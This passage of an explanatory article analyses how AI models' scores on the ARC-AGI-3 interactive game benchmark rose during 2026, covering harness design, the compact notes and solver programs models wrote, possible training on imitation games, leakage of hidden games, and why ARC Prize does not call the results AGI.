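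Frieder's agents run in Codex with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. An agent tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules, then writes the result in one of its files, which hold confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. These files remain available when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. The record of rejected ideas can keep the agent from wasting moves testing the same wrong theory twice.

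Much of the work went into shrinking the model, because the competition entry had to run on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, which would take up about 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised parts, called experts, and stored the remaining experts at three bits per parameter, a technique called quantisation. Further training, called distillation, taught the compressed model to imitate the original.

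Frieder also recorded the agents' play and used it for reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely. Six hours into its nine-hour run, one submission switched to a model trained this way. The system didn't train on the test games, so anything it learned about a particular one had to come from its context and files. But the additional training may have made it better at working out unfamiliar games in general.

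Frieder found "no silver bullet", as the title puts it, and the score came from many improvements to the design, the training and the way the model ran. The competition shows that a written record and code can support good play on hidden games, but not that they would have been enough for a model from March to play well.

### Did the launch models lack ability or the means to use it?

GPT-5.4 had much more ability than its launch score suggested. Rodionov's harness didn't tell the model the rules or goal of any game, yet it won between 91 and 138 of the 183 public levels, depending on the version and effort. To win, it had to explore, work out goals and apply rules on later levels, all of which ARC Prize thought the models did badly. The results for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also suggest that they had more ability than their launch scores showed, although their harnesses did less well.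 None of these experiments used Grok 4.20, so it is harder to judge.

The best explanation is that ARC Prize's setup made it very hard for these models to build on what they learned. A model that has to use a single reply to understand a frame of 4,096 numbers, choose a move and write down anything worth remembering can fail even if it could do each separately. In a coding harness, it can measure the frame with a script, save the result and go back over an earlier mistake. It can do much of the work without making another move in the game.

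But the launch models also lacked ability. GPT-5.4 failed to win at least 45 levels with every version of Rodionov's harness, despite having hours to think and up to 1,500 actions on each level. GPT-5.5 did much better with the same tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol eventually finished everything. Changing the model shouldn't have made so much difference if only tools had been missing. The Duck's 1.21% in June also shows how little a coding harness can achieve with a weak model under tight limits.

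It is debatable how much of the harness's contribution should count as the model's own ability. The model wrote the programs and discovered the rules, but Rodionov instructed it to keep a written account of the game, learn from failed attempts and save moves. A person who needed that advice to finish a puzzle would show less initiative than someone who solved it alone. This supports Chollet's case for testing models with a bare prompt, but not the stronger claim that the models of March 2026 couldn't learn the games.

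According to The Decoder, the foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to become part of the models. It compares these ideas to chain-of-thought prompting, in which users asked models to reason step by step before developers trained models to do so unprompted.

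## How newer models came to succeed in the standard setup

By September 2026, a model could do well on the hidden games without a custom harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set in the Standard harness. The launch models had scored 0.50% or less in almost the same setup.

### The scores after launch

ARC Prize's verified scores on the semi-private set rose slowly in spring and very fast in summer:

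| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 1 June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

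The last three Standard scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results table lists one score per model and doesn't show which setup produced it. From September on, the table appears to list the higher of the Standard and Provider Adapter scores, so Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably a Provider Adapter score.

Most of the rise came in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and Astra at the start of September. Opus 5 came out in between and nearly quadrupled the record. ARC Prize reports that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before. Opus 5 played only at High effort because the testing window was short, so it might have scored higher at another setting. Astra scored 54.8% at its own High setting, but developers define these settings differently.

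Since September, the leading models' Provider Adapter scores have been too close to tell the models apart, but their Standard scores still differ a lot. Google's Argon came out six weeks after Astra but scored about 13 points lower in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than its predecessor. The 7.6-point gain could be partly luck, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

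Not all recent models succeeded. ARC Prize lists 10.05% for xAI's Grok 4.7 in September, 5.81% for a DeepSeek model in October and 2.55% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in November. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October, about the same as GPT-5.5 in spring.

### Did the test get easier?

The test changed in a few ways, but none of the known changes could explain a rise this large. The 0.50% for Opus 4.6 already reflects the April update to the scoring formula. The new prompt, which tells models they can carry notes forward in their replies, was in place by June, before GPT-5.6 Sol's test.

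The harness seems to have handled memory the same way throughout, though two sources described it differently. In July, The Decoder described an official setup that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In September, ARC Prize said the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep.

ARC Prize spent $26,098 on Astra's best Standard run, compared with about $10,000 on Opus 4.8's run. Its testing policy caps semi-private runs at $10,000, so some earlier scores may be slightly too low if the cap ever cut a run short. But a bigger budget wouldn't have made the spring models succeed, because they often got stuck on early levels, where ARC Prize's limit on actions would have stopped them anyway.

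The models themselves must therefore account for most of the improvement.

### The notes Astra kept

In the Standard harness, a model remembers only what it writes in its replies, so good notes help a lot. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it played.

The game s5i5 has coloured mechanisms that change length, and the player works them by clicking on controls elsewhere on the screen. At frame 235, Astra wrote:

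"9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)"

Each part pairs an operation with the coordinates of the control that performs it. The 9 and 14 are colours, and the minus and plus signs presumably mean "shorten" and "lengthen". So clicking on the cell at (39,4) shortens the colour-9 mechanism, clicking on (49,18) rotates something, and clicking on (59,11) lengthens the colour-14 mechanism.

Sixteen frames earlier, Astra had recorded the state of the game in a note that began "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". "L8" is the level, "q2" is Astra's index for the rotation, and the arrow probably shows which way the colour-8 mechanism was pointing. The note also listed the mechanisms' lengths, such as "14=1", and Astra wrote down its plan as an ordered series of changes to those lengths. A model that has lost all its private reasoning can carry on from the state, the plan and the list of controls.

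These notes also take up little space. The line about the controls is 38 characters long, while a frame takes up at least 4,096. Astra could repeat the line on every turn using less than 1% of the space the frames take, so the information would stay in context even as the harness dropped the oldest messages.

Some of Astra's notes weren't algebra. In wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

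Other models had begun to do this too. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out reflection equations, which no AI model had previously done in ARC Prize's tests. Such an equation could be very useful in a game like ar25, where one object mirrors another. If the mirror line is at column 30 and an object is at column 22, its reflection is at 2 × 30 − 22 = 38. The player can then calculate where to put the line instead of finding the position by trial and error. Opus 4.7 had discovered the movable line in ar25 but never managed to use it.

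ARC Prize says Astra's notes stood out from other models' for their precision and density. It didn't test how Astra would play without them, so the replays can't show how much the notes contributed to its score. A model that understands a game will also write better notes about it. But notes can affect the score themselves. In Lencevicius's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored much lower when the prompt no longer included an invitation to write notes, with its private reasoning discarded in both cases.

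### The programs it wrote for tu93

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness that lets a model search a log of the whole game. Astra could run code in this setup too, and it wrote a different set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the game and search for a plan. ARC Prize says that for the more complex games, Astra wrote what amounted to a small software library.

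In tu93, the maze-like game with guards and patrols, it built up its tools in stages:

1. It began with `maze_solver.py`, which dealt only with finding a way through the maze.
2. It added rules for combat in `combat_solver.py`.
3. It modelled the moving patrols in `patrol_solver.py`.
4. It used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

The last program does the same job as the checking tool that Rodionov built into his harness for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

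These programs contributed nothing to the 62.7%, because the Standard harness doesn't let a model run code. ARC Prize warns against comparing the PRO-LONG results with those of its human testers, since they had no code interpreter or scratch pad. But Astra seems to have approached the games much the same way in both setups, by writing down explicit rules and working out its moves from them.

### Fewer moves than people

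ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, so they don't apply to its play in the Standard harness.

The official score hides most of this advantage because it caps each level at 115%. Without the cap, a player who wins a level in half the baseline number of actions would earn 400% under the squared ratio.

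Before the launch, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person. It now says this is true of brute-force methods, but that frontier models follow a "more binary-like pattern". Once a model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

There were signs of this before Astra. In June, Opus 4.8 won the first level of ar25 in fewer actions than the baseline, although it scored only 1.5% overall. But in Karten's Hermes runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 15 times as many actions as the human baseline on the levels it completed. ARC Prize's cut-off would have hidden wins that slow, so its results look more all-or-nothing than they are. The cut-off doesn't explain why Astra usually beat the baseline, however.

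Beating the human baseline doesn't make Astra better than the best human players. The testers' pay and time limit also gave them a reason to save time but not moves. A person may press a key a few extra times because it is quicker than thinking, while a model loses nothing by thinking first.

Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but it used far more resources. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, about a twenty-fifth as much. It also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity.

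### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC Prize mostly credits better reasoning for the newer models' success. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped the model explore and plan on its own. It later called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" and meaningful progress towards generalization.

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team, in its December results, connected success at the games with the year's AI-assisted proofs in mathematics, including those for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. The team said that both draw on the ability to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore.

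However, a model could be very good at mathematics and still do badly at the games. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, yet it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Losing its reasoning explains part of the low score, but Astra also lost its reasoning in the Standard harness and scored eight times as high.

The older ARC puzzles don't predict success at the games very well either. Between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose only from 92.5% to 95.0%. This may just mean that there was little room left to improve. A comparison further from the ceiling is more revealing:

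| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The two models are almost level on the static puzzles and about 70 points apart on the games. Some of the gap may come from differences in test setup, since ARC Prize doesn't say which setup it used for each score. But Sonnet 5.5 probably also had a skill that the static puzzles don't test.

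Training on long interactive tasks could have taught it that skill. A model that learns to use a computer or fix a large program has to try something, look at the result, keep track of what has changed and continue for hundreds of steps. OpenAI describes Astra as the leading model for computer use, browsing and software engineering, and credits it broadly to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. This fits the explanation, but OpenAI doesn't link any particular kind of training to the ARC-AGI-3 score.

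A developer could test the idea by training two models that differ only in whether their training included long interactive tasks, then having both play the hidden games. Outsiders can't do this, and a company has little commercial reason to publish the result.

### Did developers train on similar games?

The newer models may also have succeeded because developers trained them on imitations of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet and colleagues had already raised this concern about the older puzzles in January, partly because Gemini 3 had used ARC's colour code unprompted.

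The games are harder to imitate than the puzzles, but a determined developer could do it. The 25 public games show the format, and ARC Prize had recorded more than a million plays by the start of May. A model could write thousands of new games with hidden rules. A program can check whether a player has won, so the developer could then use reinforcement learning to reward wins.

ARC Prize allows anyone to use the public games for research and development. Under its policy, however, it may remove results and bar the developer from future tests if it finds that someone has targeted its evaluation sets. Practising on home-made games of the same general kind would fall between that permitted use and targeting the evaluation sets.

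The laboratories' statements don't settle whether they did this. The timing would allow it, since Opus 5 came out four months after the public games and Astra more than five months after. Several companies' results also improved sharply within a short time, but shared progress in training agents could produce the same pattern.

The best test would use new games that demand the same abilities but look different and have new kinds of mechanics. A model that had only practised imitations should do much worse on them. When Han and colleagues redrew the public games in 3D, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its skill, but they didn't change the rules or test Astra.

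Even if developers did train on imitations, the score might still be informative, because the semi-private games mostly use mechanics that don't appear in the public ones, and a model still has to discover them by playing. The score would then show that a model can learn new games of a familiar kind, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can cope with something unlike anything in its training.

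### Could the hidden games have leaked?

ARC Prize acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time" from the semi-private games, because every test of a commercial model exposes them to its developer's servers. It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it turns off web search during tests so that a model can't leak a game to the web. It also takes donations from AI laboratories but says donors get no access to the hidden games.

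A leak is unlikely to explain Astra's score in September. A developer's servers receive a level's frames only if a model reaches that level. OpenAI's previous models had scored 7.78% at best, so they had probably reached few of the late levels, which account for most of the score. The records of those tests would also have been mostly failed attempts.

Astra's dependence on memory is further evidence against a leak. If the model had learned the rules of the hidden games in training, it would have known them on every turn, and losing its private reasoning should have made little difference. But it scored far lower in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter at every effort level. Argon's score differed by almost 48 points between the two setups. Both models seem to have worked out the games as they played.

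The same is true of the public games, which models could have seen in training. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Opus 5 rarely showed that they understood a mechanic before it first took effect. A model that had memorised the games should have shown this much more often, although it might not have written down everything it knew.

The prize competition shows that systems can reach high scores without leaked games. ARC Prize bases the final ranking on the fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, and Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder's system did about as well on the competition's public leaderboard. These systems had advantages that the Standard harness doesn't offer, such as Frieder's reusable scripts and files, so we can't infer from their scores how Astra got its own.

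ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Models are more likely to have trained on the public games, so if the gap between the two sets shrinks, the hidden games may have become exposed. Three models have published scores on both sets in ARC Prize's setup:

| Model | Public | Semi-private | Gap in points | Semi-private as a share of public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
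| Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.5% | 3.4 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.33% | 7.78% | 5.6 | 58% |
| Opus 5 | 40.68% | 30.16% | 10.5 | 74% |

The gap between the two sets grew in points, which is reassuring, but shrank as a proportion, which could be a sign of a leak. The proportional gap would probably shrink even without a leak, because a strong model does well on both sets and can't score above 100% on either. The Provider Adapter scores are now so close to 100% that this comparison provides very little evidence.

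It also depends on which set is harder. The designers said at launch that they had made the public games easier, but ARC Prize now says in its policy that the public games are harder and that semi-private scores should be higher. The policy doesn't explain the reversal. If ARC Prize changed its position because newer models did better on the semi-private games, those games may be easier for strong models, but a leak would also raise scores on them.

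Leaks are a greater concern for results after September. ARC Prize published 12 semi-private results for Astra, covering six effort levels in two setups. In the Provider Adapter, Astra won nearly every level, so almost all the hidden levels have passed through OpenAI's servers together with the winning moves. The agreements should have prevented OpenAI from keeping this data, but GPT-6.2's 100% in November is still weaker evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar games than Astra's first results were.

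ARC Prize could check the semi-private results by making a small set of new games that are as difficult for people as the semi-private ones and testing Astra and GPT-6.2 on it once. If their scores fell sharply, the semi-private results would look suspect. ARC Prize could also test them on the fully private set, but that would expose those games too. Its long-term answer is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

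### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on Astra's 99.9% score. ARC Prize says only that Astra "clears this bar", meaning that the model can build a working account of an unfamiliar game and pursue a goal without specific instructions. It said at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it still holds that view.

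ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn to do anything people can learn to do, with no more experience than they need. The benchmark covers only a small part of that. Its games are deterministic, so a player who has tested a rule properly can rely on it. Their goals are also closed: every level has a fixed winning condition, and the game shows the player when they have met it. ARC Prize says the real world is more complex and open-ended.

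Those limits apply equally to the failure in March. The launch models struggled with small, predictable worlds in which every level could be won, and the newer models can master worlds of that kind.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with original ideas rather than applying known ones.
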